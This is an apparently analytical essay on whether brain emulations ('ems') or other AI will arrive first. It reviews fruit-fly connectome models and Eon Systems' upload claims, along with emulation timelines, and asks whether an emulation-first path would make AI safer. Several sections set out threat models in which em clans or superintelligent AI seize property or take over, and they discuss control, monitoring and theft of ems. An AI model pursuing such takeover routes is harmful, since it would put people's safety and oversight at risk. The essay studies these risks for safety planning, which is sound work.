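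Hanson stressed in 1994 that the era might still seem long to those living in it. Fast uploads would write its history, and they would care more about its wars, discoveries and revolutions than about how many days it had lasted. That matters a great deal to ems, who could have whole civilisations before AI replaced them. But humans would still have only a year or two to prepare for the AI that ems will build.

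Caplan used this difference in speed to argue against the hope that humans could live safely on their investments. He calculated that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance in one human year would be around 40%, which assumes about a hundred generations in the year. At a thousandfold speed-up, with 25 years to a generation, there would be 40 generations and the chance would be about 18%, which is still alarming. Hanson replied that Caplan had misread him as offering more reassurance than he could, and that even if humans survived the em era, he could say little about what came next. He also told MIT IDE that after the era "something else may happen, I know not what".

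The same arithmetic applies to inventing AI. If each generation of ems had a 2% chance of succeeding, the chance of success within one calendar year would be about 55%. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Alexander's review, concluded that Hanson's scenario was very incomplete. He expected ems to build superintelligent AI after about two years, and thought humans' fate would then depend on who had built it and how hard they had tried to make it safe.

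## Which comes first, emulation or other AI?

In 2008 Hanson expected emulation to arrive in two to six decades, or between 2028 and 2068. He projected this from trends in the technologies that emulation needs. He expected other AI to take longer, because experienced researchers had told him that their fields had come only 5–10% of the way in twenty years.

These methods fail in different ways. Projecting trends works badly if a necessary technology has no steady trend, and progress in modelling brain cells was much less steady than progress in computers. Asking researchers how far they have come assumes they will cover the rest of the distance by the same methods. Someone who had spent twenty years writing grammar rules by hand might correctly say she had covered 5% of the distance, but Hanson could learn nothing from her answer about a method that didn't use grammar rules.

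Sandberg tried to deal with the uncertainty more formally. His 2014 working paper, *Monte Carlo Model of Brain Emulation Development*, describes a program that calculates an arrival date many times, each time drawing random values for unknowns such as how much computing an em needs. If emulation arrives at all, the model gives a 50% chance of arrival before 2059. The middle half of the dates runs from 2047 to 2074. These results are only as reliable as the ranges Sandberg put into the model, but they at least show that a forecast has to allow for a wide range of dates.

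Yudkowsky instead expected other AI to come first, because he thought that anyone able to make ems cheap could already write an AI. He argued more about the order than about the dates.

### What neuroscientists can measure

Emulation needs recordings of living brains as well as maps of dead ones, because the recordings show how the mapped cells behave. Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody has yet recorded any animal's whole brain at the level of single neurons. The best attempts have covered about half the neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and about 80% of the brain of a larval zebrafish. Most of these recordings take between one and thirty images a second, which is too slow to catch individual spikes. They last minutes or hours, usually with the animal's head held still.

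In mice, researchers can record about a million neurons at once, roughly twenty times a second. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, estimates that a full recording of a human brain would need 86 billion neurons at 200 times a second, or 17.2 trillion measurements every second, which is 860,000 times the current rate in mice. Zanichelli and colleagues say that this recording capacity has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, recording a whole mouse brain is about four decades away and recording a whole human brain about eight and a half decades away, though physical limits may stop progress before then.

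A human emulation this century therefore probably depends on a shortcut in which researchers learn from small animals how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its behaviour, then use this to predict from scans alone how human neurons behave. Schons calls this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

Mapping the brain's wiring has gone better than recording its activity. Researchers now have complete wiring diagrams of a male and a female adult fruit fly, and about ten of worms. The largest detailed reconstruction in a mammal covers a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, about 0.2% of the mouse's brain. Another team has imaged a cubic millimetre of human cortex containing about 16,000 cells, but people have fully checked only 104 of them.

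Software traces each neuron through thousands of images, and people then correct it where it has split one neuron in two or joined two together. This correction, called proofreading, used to be the most expensive part of mapping a brain. Schons cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, for mapping all 70 million neurons of a mouse. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and human proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron. Twenty electron microscopes would run for about five years, and the whole project would take up to seventeen years.

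Schons says he found the idea of emulation absurd when he read those figures, but has since changed his mind. In 2025 Google released PATHFINDER, a tracing program that cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. If that held for a whole mouse brain, proofreading would cost between $90 million and $260 million, about the same as the imaging. A nonprofit called E11 Bio is trying to make tracing easier by giving each neuron its own combination of coloured protein labels. Schons now thinks a full mouse brain could be mapped in about five years for $100 million, though elsewhere in the essay he says the first map would cost in the low hundreds of millions.

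Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation, or fewer than 5,000 including neighbouring fields. Because the field is so small, progress could speed up a lot with more funding, or stall if a few laboratories lost theirs.

### The fruit fly that tastes sugar

The best evidence that a wiring diagram can predict behaviour comes from a model of the fruit fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons using a simple rule. Each neuron adds up the signals it receives, which leak away over time, and it fires and resets if the total reaches a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons determines how strongly one affects the other, and each neuron's predicted neurotransmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits. The researchers took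 nearly everything else from earlier work and had only to adjust how much a single synapse changes the voltage of the next neuron.

They then switched on the neurons that detect sugar. In a real fly, sugar makes the proboscis extend, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts its largest segment. MN9 fired in all 100 runs of the model. When they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one of 100 runs, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

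A harder test used 106 types of neuron from the feeding region. The model predicted that 11 of them would fire MN9 when activated. Shiu and colleagues then bred flies whose neurons they could switch on with light. Activating the neurons lifted the proboscis for 10 of those 11 types, and for 4 of the 95 types that the model had predicted would not fire MN9.

That makes 101 correct predictions out of 106, or 95%. But most neurons have no effect on the proboscis, so predicting "no effect" every time would have scored 87%. A better measure is that the model found 10 of the 14 neuron types that do affect it, with one false alarm. That is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, but it covers only one movement of one body part.

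Some of the mistakes show what the wiring leaves out. Neurons in the model are silent until activated, so an inhibitory neuron switched on by itself has no activity to suppress. In a living brain, it might silence a second inhibitory neuron and so let a third neuron fire. Shiu and colleagues suspect that this is why the model missed a cell type called Phantom. It also missed one called Usnea, which seems to act through neuropeptides, signalling chemicals that the model does not include.

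### Did anyone upload a fly in 2026?

In March 2026 a San Francisco start-up, Eon Systems, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and eats. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called it "a real uploaded animal" with 91% behaviour accuracy. The announcement doesn't explain how the 91% was measured. It happens to match the 10 correct predictions out of 11 in the 2024 study, but that would be very different from getting 91% of a fly's behaviour right.

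Two days later, Eon Systems published a more careful account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). According to it, the demonstration joins the 2024 brain model to an existing model of a fly's body, which has 87 joints and moves in a physics simulator. The program passes information between the two every 15 milliseconds. Virtual sugar on a leg activates taste neurons in the brain, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae. The program then reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. One pair steers, another type sets the walking speed, and MN9 starts feeding.

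A real fly has more than a thousand of these command neurons, but the engineers used only a few and chose by hand how strongly each would affect the body. Separate controllers, not the brain model, work out how to move the legs, and these had been trained to imitate real flies. A model of the visual system also feeds activity into the brain model, but Eon Systems describes this as "somewhat decorative" because it has little effect on what the simulated fly does.

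Zanichelli and colleagues list five requirements for a *minimal* emulation in the web edition of their report. Such an emulation has to include nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses, represent different cell types, treat each neuron as at least a point that fires, and run on the timescale of spikes. The fly's brain model meets the requirements for the synapse map, the treatment of neurons and the timescale. It does less well on cell types, since apart from their wiring, its neurons differ mainly in whether they excite or inhibit. It includes 127,400 of about 140,000 neurons, or 91%, which meets the 90% threshold in the original report but not the 95% threshold in the web edition.

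The brain model is close to a minimal emulation, though whether it qualifies is debatable. But the definition deliberately leaves out how faithful an emulation is. This one can't learn, never gets hungry or tired, and has no hormones. It would also be odd to call it an upload of a particular fly, since it has no memories that anyone has tested. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study, co-wrote the report that supplies the definition and owns shares in Eon, as disclosed in the report.

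The walking is a weaker achievement than the brain model. Shortly after the video came out, a team led by Bing Wen Brunton at the University of Washington connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained the combination to walk. The Transmitter describes the result in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. A worm has no legs, so the ability to walk on six of them came from the training, not from the worm's wiring.

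Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the same body in this way might produce a walking fly. The Transmitter reported that Eon used reinforcement learning to join the parts, while Eon describes controllers trained by imitation. In both accounts, the part trained to walk was separate from the connectome. Shiu partly agreed with the critics, saying the model was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

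The obvious check is to put a shuffled brain in the same body and see whether the fly behaves any worse. Shiu and colleagues had run that kind of control for feeding in 2024, but Eon had not published enough detail for outsiders to judge whether its walking fly would pass. In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on emulation, says developers should also show that activity inside the model matches activity inside a living fly, including when the fly isn't doing a task. That seems the right test for emulating people, because two brains that perform the same task may have nothing else in common.

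Hanson and Sandberg are both among the advisers Andregg thanked in his announcement. Another adviser, Kenneth Hayworth of the Brain Preservation Foundation, said he had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Hanson reposted the comment, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*

In September, Google and Janelia published a map of a male fly that covers the brain and the rest of the central nervous system, according to *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026). *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) puts its size at over 166,000 neurons and about 125 million synapses. The female map that Eon used leaves out the nerve cord, which controls the legs. With the male map, a future model could include the fly's own walking circuits instead of borrowed controllers.

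Programmers immediately used the new map to play computer games such as *Doom* and *Beat Saber*. Leong thought this showed how useful the map was. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) found that most of the demonstrations with available code did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The *Beat Saber* fly's creator said that it had overlearned one song and couldn't play others. Like the worm in the fly's body, these games are poor evidence about emulation, because a flexible enough connection between the brain and the controls can do the playing.

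Computing power no longer limits work on insect brains. A model of a *Drosophila* brain now fits on a gaming computer, and *FPGAFly* (2026) describes running all 166,700 neurons in the map of a male fly on a single programmable chip.

### When might a human brain follow?

Schons expects a well-validated emulation of a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he thinks a convincing mouse could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic. The mouse could cost ten times as much and take ten years longer, and the human could take another 20 to 50 years. He based the dates on falling costs and on conversations with dozens of experts.

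The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, also said in May 2026 that emulating a fly or fish was three to eight years away, and a human probably a few decades. One of its scientists co-wrote the report on which Schons worked, so this isn't independent support. Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Nobody has a wiring diagram of a mouse brain yet, so mapping would have to progress faster than even Schons expects, and a working model would have to follow almost immediately.

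The early part of Hanson's range now looks almost impossible, but the later part, which includes Schons's late 2040s and Sandberg's 2059, is still possible.

However, Schons is forecasting something easier than an em. He expects researchers to combine data from many brains, which would produce a generic human brain without any particular person's memories. Hanson's scenario needs a copy of someone who can already do a job. A generic brain might learn accounting if its builders had got the rules of learning right, but it would not know accounting at the start. A working copy of an individual would probably come later, because it would need a detailed scan of that person's brain as well as everything the generic model needed.

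Of the three technologies Hanson projected, computing has come closest to meeting his expectations. Schons estimates that emulating a human brain with simple model neurons would take about 20,000 of today's graphics chips, and AI companies already own more than that. Measurement and modelling have fallen behind, so the first successful project may have the computers to run its emulation straight away.

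It still couldn't run many ems. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, one em would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. That is hundreds or thousands of times the cost of employing a person. Computers should be much cheaper by the 2040s, but at today's prices the first em would be too expensive for anyone to put to work, as Hanson expected.

### How far has other AI come?

In 2008 no program could do a lawyer's or an engineer's work. Companies now sell language models that write and correct software, and the engineers who build these models use them to develop the next ones. People still disagree widely about how much remains to be done.

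Part of the disagreement is about what counts as AI having arrived. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060. But when asked about machines being able to take over every *occupation*, the researchers gave a combined date of 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so these answers can't both be right, and the gap of almost seventy years suggests that the respondents had no firm picture of either event.

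Forecasters who follow the technology closely tend to give earlier dates. Karpathy said in October 2025 that human-level AI was about a decade away, arguing against people who expected it much sooner. Some leaders of AI companies expect it within a few years.

The survey's date of 2047 is close to Schons's date for a human emulation, but there are several reasons to doubt that emulation and other AI will arrive at about the same time. Schons's date is optimistic, depends on earlier successes with smaller brains, and is for a generic brain. The survey is three years old, and models have become much more capable since.

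Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, while Zanichelli and colleagues put worldwide funding for basic neuroscience at roughly $0.5 billion a year over the past two decades. Part of the explanation is Hanson's point that unfinished software sells, whereas an almost-finished emulation does not.

For emulation to come first, AI has to stay below human level for at least two decades while neuroscience goes roughly as well as its supporters hope. AI might hit an obstacle, or governments might stop its development. But it would be strange for an obstacle to leave AI permanently unable to do human work after it had come this far, and a general loss of interest in computing would hurt emulation too. The 5% chance that the reader in the earlier example gave emulation of being first is, if anything, too high.

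### Could AI speed emulation up?

AI has already helped with work towards emulation. PATHFINDER is a neural network, and without such programs, human proofreading of a map of a mouse brain would still cost billions of dollars. More capable AI could presumably design experiments, write simulation software and work out better models of cells from the same data.

Schons doubts that these gains would speed up the whole process. Emulation has dozens of steps that depend on one another, and many involve handling tissue, so chemistry and physics determine how long those steps take. Even if an AI traced neurons instantly, the laboratory work would be as slow as before.

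Even an AI far better than any human scientist would face some of these delays. Laboratory-grown neurons need weeks or months to mature before anyone can test how they learn. Scanning destroys the brain, so a team that failed to label an important protein can't go back and look for it. A careful team would therefore scan and emulate at least one mouse before trying a person, and would run the emulation long enough to see whether it stayed healthy. The whole sequence might take a year or more after the AI arrived, even with unlimited money. This is a guess, but reducing the time to days would take a surprising discovery, such as a way to scan a living brain in full detail.

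The speed-up also can't do much to change the order. An AI that could do most of the scientists' work on emulation would be the kind of human-level machine intelligence that emulation was supposed to precede, so the more emulation depends on such help, the more likely ems are to arrive second. Weaker AI is a partial exception, because programs like PATHFINDER can bring emulation closer without being able to do a scientist's job. But the same companies are using weaker AI to build stronger AI, and that work involves much less waiting for tissue.

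### What the debaters got right and wrong

Neither technology has reached human level, so the argument about order is not settled. But Yudkowsky's ordering, which Scott Alexander endorsed in his 2016 review of *The Age of Em*, looks far better than Hanson's. Hanson's mistake seems to have been mostly in his forecast for AI, since emulation may yet arrive within the range he gave. The researchers he relied on may even have been right about how slowly their own methods were improving, but a different method overtook theirs.

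Neither man expected that method to win. In a December 2008 post called "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", Yudkowsky mocked people who hoped that neural networks would produce intelligence without anyone having to understand it. Developers have since made a lot of progress by doing roughly that. Yudkowsky thought progress depended on deep insight, which a small group might have, but today's models have needed enormous amounts of data and computing as well as good ideas.

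Hanson thought an AI would need a vast amount of knowledge. In "I Heart CYC", posted the same month, he praised Cyc, a project whose staff had spent decades typing common-sense facts into a database. He was right that knowledge matters a great deal, but language models acquired theirs by learning to predict text, and Cyc's hand-built database played no important part.

Yudkowsky returned to the argument in 2017, after DeepMind had built AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Within three days it was stronger than the version that had beaten one of the world's best players the year before. In "AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate", he pointed out that it used a fairly simple design and threw away centuries of human knowledge of Go. He admitted that he had lost money betting against its predecessor, and concluded that reality was even further from Hanson's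 view than his own view was.

Hanson replied in "What Evidence in AlphaGo Zero?" that one large advance on a narrow task is little evidence of whether a single advance could produce general intelligence. A program can generate as much Go practice as it needs because the game has fixed rules and a clear winner, which most jobs lack.

Language models have made it harder to say who was right in this exchange. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, they depend heavily on what people already know, which fits Hanson's view better. But a single model can write contracts, translate them and correct the software that stores them, which fits Yudkowsky's view better than Hanson's expectation that AI would grow out of many separate tools.

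Hanson did better on how projects would compete. He expected the leaders in machine intelligence to have close rivals, spend huge sums and sell unfinished products, and the AI industry has so far looked much like this. Several companies offer models of similar ability, staff move between them, and a company that pulls ahead has usually kept its lead for months, not years. Yudkowsky can fairly reply that his argument was about what happens after an AI becomes good enough to redesign itself, which none has yet done without human help.

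## Would it be safer if emulation came first?

Hanson left other machine intelligences out of his emulation scenario so that he could analyse it. Other writers compared emulation with the alternatives and asked whether people would be safer if ems arrived before other human-level AI, and if so, whether somebody should pay to speed emulation up. Ems now look very unlikely to come first without help, so the answer depends largely on what a deliberate effort could achieve.

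Anna Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, argued that a world of ems would not last, because ems could design AGI faster than humans could. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means de novo AI that can do at least what humans can.) She listed four outcomes that would last: totalitarianism, human extinction, a controlled intelligence explosion, and an uncontrolled one. She reasoned that emulation should come first if it makes the good outcomes more likely, and she thought it probably did.

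Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* mentions an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI. The vast majority thought emulation would be a safer way to reach AGI.

### A head start for careful researchers

Much of Salamon's case is that ems running faster than humans would have more time to design safe AI. By her account, the United States was four years ahead of the next country in building an atomic bomb. If an em project had the same lead, and enough hardware to run its ems a thousand times faster than humans, the ems would have 4,000 years of their own time to work before a rival caught up. Bostrom gives a similar example in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, in which a six-month lead at a speed-up of 100,000 gives each em 50,000 years to work on the control problem. This is the problem of how to make an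 AI do what its makers intended even when it is far more capable than they are. A leader who used those six months to form a singleton could give its researchers as long as they liked.

Fast ems might also find it easier to supervise AI experiments. Salamon quoted Yudkowsky's joke, "Moore's Law of Mad Science", that the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Part of this trend would stop for ems, because new chips that run an experimental AI twice as fast would also run the ems watching it twice as fast. The AI would seem no quicker to them than before.

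A project could also prepare before it had a working em. Psychologists already know a lot about humans, so the project could decide whom to scan and design institutions for the ems to work in. It could then test each em repeatedly, restarting from the same file each time. Salamon compared the result to the Panopticon, a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. She called this vision dystopian and accepted that moral objections might prevent it.

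Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because computers would be slower and ems would change the world more gradually. But on slow computers, a four-year lead would give the leading project's ems at most four years of thought. A project therefore probably couldn't have both a gradual transition and thousands of years of extra research.

### Would ems stay trustworthy?

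Bostrom considers three possible advantages of ems over other AI, though he has doubts about each: they would have human motives, their abilities would be better understood, and their takeoff might be slower.

*Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, points out that copying someone's values might take a more faithful emulation than copying her ability to work. An em could therefore be a capable worker without fully inheriting her original's motives. Even a perfect copy would have ordinary human failings, and Bostrom thought it hard to predict how anyone would behave after becoming superhumanly intelligent and getting a chance to rule the world. One member of the reading group suggested looking at elephants, which do not hunt or make war, but another replied that elephants kill hundreds of people a year.

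Another problem with the long head start is that nobody knows what 4,000 years of experience would do to a person's values. A project can prevent such changes by restoring ems from an early copy, as in Shulman's story of the loyal officers, but a researcher whose problem takes centuries to solve can't keep starting again. She could leave notes, but each new copy would have to spend more of her life reading them. The plan therefore needs very long-lived ems for the work in which a change of values would do the most damage.

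Values can also change across a population even when no individual changes her mind. Suppose one em in a thousand copies herself whenever she can afford to, and ems like her double in number every month while the rest double every two months. After 20 months they make up about half the population. If the project chose its originals so carefully that only one in a million was like her, reaching half would take 40 months. Careful selection of the first ems therefore gives only temporary protection unless somebody also controls copying. Salamon also worried about this kind of competition, and about clans of copies taking over.

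The claim that people understand human abilities holds best for unaltered ems. Bostrom observed that people could know what a scanned person can do without knowing how she would respond to changes meant to make her smarter. Salamon warned that ems could quickly become inhuman once people started editing them. Bostrom thought that careful programmers might design an AI to remain understandable as it changed. Developers of today's language models have not managed this, so ems compare more favourably with AI than they did in 2014. However, developers can retrain a model that behaves badly and test it millions of times, while doing the same to an em would mean experimenting on a person.

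Bostrom saw no clear reason to expect a slower takeoff with emulation. Ems might need more computing power than other AI, which would leave less spare hardware for a sudden expansion. They might also outdo humans only in speed and numbers, while an AI could combine all the available computers into one much smarter mind. But *Superintelligence 27* notes that emulation might arrive abruptly, because an almost-finished em is of little use. Bostrom added that a slower takeoff would make it more likely that several powers share the world, and he very much doubted that this would be good.

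### Adding up two transitions

The arrival of ems would not remove the danger from de novo AI, because ems or humans could still build it afterwards. Bostrom therefore counted two dangerous transitions if emulation came first and one if AI came first. Let *p*₁ be the chance that the arrival of ems leads to catastrophe, for example through a takeover by a group of copies. Let *p*₂ be the chance that the later arrival of AI does, given that people survived the ems. The total is:

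total risk = p₁ + (1 − p₁) × p₂

The factor (1 − *p*₁) is there because AI can cause a catastrophe only if ems have not already caused one.

Suppose *p*₁ is 10%, and the risk from going straight to AI is 30%. If ems did nothing to make AI safer, *p*₂ would also be 30%, and the total would be 10% + 0.9 × 30% = 37%. The total is below 30% only if *p*₂ is less than 20/90, or about 22%. Ems would therefore have to cut the risk from AI by more than a quarter to make up for the risk they add.

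The table shows how low the later AI risk has to be for other starting numbers. All of them are only illustrative.

| Risk from the arrival of ems | If going straight to AI carries a 10% risk | 30% risk | 60% risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | Below 5.3% | Below 26.3% | Below 57.9% |
| 10% | Emulation first cannot help | Below 22.2% | Below 55.6% |
| 20% | Emulation first cannot help | Below 12.5% | Below 50% |

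Someone who thinks AI is fairly safe has little to gain from adding a second dangerous technology, but those who expect AI to go badly more often than not have reason to favour emulation first even if ems would reduce that risk only slightly. Bostrom reached the same conclusion without numbers. He thought having ems first would probably make the arrival of AI less dangerous, but its effect on total risk was very unclear. He saw emulation first as attractive only for people who were quite pessimistic about humans managing AI by themselves.

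He gave two main reasons why *p*₂ might be lower. Ems would be closer than humans to the AI in speed and number, so they might be better able to control it, though he did not give this much weight because the gap could still be wide. The leading em project would also have extra time. But if many projects have ems, the reckless ones also get more time. A thousandfold speed-up gives both a careful laboratory and a competitor who doesn't care about safety a thousand years of thought per calendar year. The benefit depends on whether careful people would have a larger share of the world's ems than they now have of its AI researchers, or would at least get their ems first.

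### What a push might produce instead

Nobody can directly choose whether emulation or another kind of AI arrives first. A funder can only pay for emulation research, which might produce neuromorphic AI instead. Bostrom considered this the most significant further argument against promoting emulation. He expected neuromorphic AI to be more dangerous on average than AI designed from first principles, because its builders could copy parts of the brain without understanding how the whole system worked. Unlike an emulation, it would not have human motives by default.

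Salamon identified three main inputs to emulation: hardware, brain imaging, and the computational neuroscience needed to interpret the images. All three also help people build neuromorphic (brain-like) AI. She thought hardware would be hard to influence, and that neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck and therefore a natural place to spend money. But discoveries about how the brain computes are also what builders of neuromorphic AI would most want. Eckersley and Sandberg suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before scientists fully understand them. That order would also give builders of neuromorphic AI less to copy.

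In *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) asked people at an Oxford conference what the first human-level machine intelligence would be like. Of the 32 who answered, 8 expected something close to an emulation, 12 expected brain-inspired AI, and 12 expected AI built from scratch. The poll was small and informal, but it suggests why people worried that work on emulation would produce something other than an emulation.

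For example, suppose AI built from scratch still carries a 30% risk and neuromorphic AI carries a 40% risk. Suppose also that ems would cut the later AI risk to 15%, bringing the total risk to 23.5% if emulation comes first. Getting emulation first then lowers the risk by 6.5 percentage points, while getting neuromorphic AI first raises it by 10. Pushing for emulation therefore does more harm than good unless it is at least about one and a half times as likely to lead to emulation first as to neuromorphic AI first.

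A two-day workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit considered these questions and advised against speeding emulation up. The deciding reason was that emulation research would, if anything, bring machine intelligence sooner and leave people less time to prepare. The participants put the chance of a good outcome at only about 14% if de novo AI came first, which implies a risk of 86%. If ems carried a 10% risk of their own, emulation first would still be safer as long as it reduced the later risk from AI to below 84%. The participants could therefore have preferred that emulation come first and still opposed funding work to speed it up.

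Scientific American considers a more cautious step: holding back the research that emulation depends on. If ems replaced humans and were not conscious, the world would lose everything that makes life worth living. But neuroscience improves medicine, and better imaging helps detect landmines. The article concludes that these near-term benefits probably outweigh the risks, at least for now.

The spillover argument is somewhat weaker now than it was in 2014. Language models have reached their present abilities with little recent help from neuroscience, and AI companies already spend far more than the whole emulation field does. Another $100 million for brain maps therefore seems unlikely to speed up AI much. But in that case, it would also be too little to put emulation ahead.

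### Stolen ems and frightened rivals

Even if ems came first, the leader could use its head start for safety research only if it kept its technology to itself, which is why Eckersley and Sandberg's question about computer security matters. If a thief copied the project's scans and cell models, a rival with enough computers could start work at the same speed, and the leader would lose the 4,000 years.

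The size of an em gives some protection against theft, because sending one out of the building would take months and somebody ought to notice. But an intruder who took control of the computers could put the ems to work where they were, alter them, or threaten to hurt them. A project that relied on ems of trusted people would therefore have to keep checking that they had not been altered. Ems could help by checking their own software for flaws, but stolen ems could spend just as long looking for flaws in it.

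Better security would also make language models harder to steal, and they are much smaller files than emulations. A funder who is unsure what will come first would therefore probably do better to spend on security than on emulation.

A large head start also gives rivals a reason to attack. A country four years behind in an ordinary race can hope to catch up, but if it learns that the leader's ems are about to gain 4,000 years of thought, it may decide this is its last chance to stop the leader. Bostrom warned that a country falling behind in a race it expects to have one winner might launch a desperate strike. The leader could promise that its ems would work only on safety, but the same ems could design weapons, and the rival could not easily check what they were doing.

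### Would ems still help if AI came first?

People have continued to explore emulation as a safety strategy. The Foresight Institute (2023), a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, held a workshop on whether to accelerate emulation as differential technology development, which means speeding up safer technologies relative to more dangerous ones. It listed three conditions for the strategy to work: AGI must not be extremely close, a concerted effort must be able to speed emulation up a lot, and the speed-up must not create other risks or ethical problems. In May 2024 the institute brought 60 experts to Berkeley to discuss how emulation and other brain technologies could help align AGI with human values. Sandberg co-chaired the meeting.

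The Foresight Institute's condition about AGI now looks the hardest to meet. A human em is decades away even on optimistic estimates, so unless AI progress stalls, ems will arrive after AGI, when they may no longer be useful.

Ems probably would not be cost-effective for ordinary intellectual work. At today's prices, an em that needed 20,000 chips would cost about $40,000 an hour to run, 200 times as much as a senior researcher paid $200 an hour. Creating the em would also require a scan that kills the person. A project that wants a thousand trusted people to work on AI safety can hire them instead. Human-level AI would make ems even less competitive, since companies would buy it widely only if it cost no more than human labour.

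The first ems would also lack the speed that made the head start attractive. To run in real time, a model that updates every synapse a thousand times a second must finish each step within a millisecond. At a speed-up of 1,000, it must finish within a microsecond. Light travels 300 metres in that time, and a message between two machines in a data centre can easily take longer. At Bostrom's speed-up of 100,000, each step must take no more than ten nanoseconds, in which light travels three metres. The Fudan simulation of simplified neurons ran 120 times slower than real time, so it would have to run 120,000 times faster to give Salamon's project its 4,000 years. Special-purpose computers might eventually manage this, but by then other AI would have had just as long to improve.

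The hope that researchers could learn what human values are by studying an em seems a weak reason to build one early. Researchers can already interview living people, and language models have learned a good deal about human values from what people write. A single em would also have only one person's values. Studying it might show how a brain stores and weighs its values, which no interview can, but much of that knowledge would come from the neuroscience needed to build the em.

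A better use would be to make people smarter in small steps. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary, describes a January 2026 panel where Sandberg and Yudkowsky discussed ems. According to the summary, Sandberg still considers emulation a viable path to superintelligence, though a slow, messy and expensive one, and he expects AI to make it easier by lowering the cost of data centres. Ems would keep human values, at least at first.

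Yudkowsky expects disaster from any superintelligence whose makers cannot see how it works, but Stellar Moments reports that he has "some hope" for making humans smarter. He imagined a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploads modifying one of their number, observing the result, and gradually working up to superintelligence, or at least far enough to solve the alignment problem. He reasoned that many humans start out friendly and that others can tell whether a change has really made one of them smarter, whereas a young AI saying the right things is no assurance of either.

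Bostrom's doubts about modified ems apply to this plan. Ninety-nine suspicious colleagues would probably notice if an upgrade made someone cruel or confused, but they might miss the change if it made her cleverer than they were and good at hiding what she wanted. Small steps would help, because each new version would be only slightly smarter than her judges, and they could restore her from a saved copy if they disagreed about her. The plan still seems more promising than trusting ems just because they used to be human.

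Cost would not rule it out. At 20,000 chips each, a hundred ems would need two million chips and about $35 billion a year at today's prices, which is a fraction of what companies spend on AI. But the ems would need time to work, and AI companies would have to stop building better AI in the meantime. At the same panel, Yudkowsky described an agreement between the United States and China that nobody may build such AI. If North Korea broke it, the two countries would bomb its data centres.

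Even under such an agreement, faster emulation research might not make much difference. It wouldn't matter if the pause were sure to last, because ems would arrive eventually anyway, or if the pause collapsed within weeks, because they would arrive too late. Suppose the pause has a one-in-twelve chance of ending each month, and that researchers, perhaps with help from the AI they already have, need twelve months to produce the first ems. The pause then has about a 35% chance of lasting long enough, or 38% if earlier investment had saved a month. Without powerful AI to help, the work would take decades, and the pause would have to last as long. Someone who wants Yudkowsky's hundred uploads to have a chance would probably achieve more by working on the treaty than by funding emulation research.
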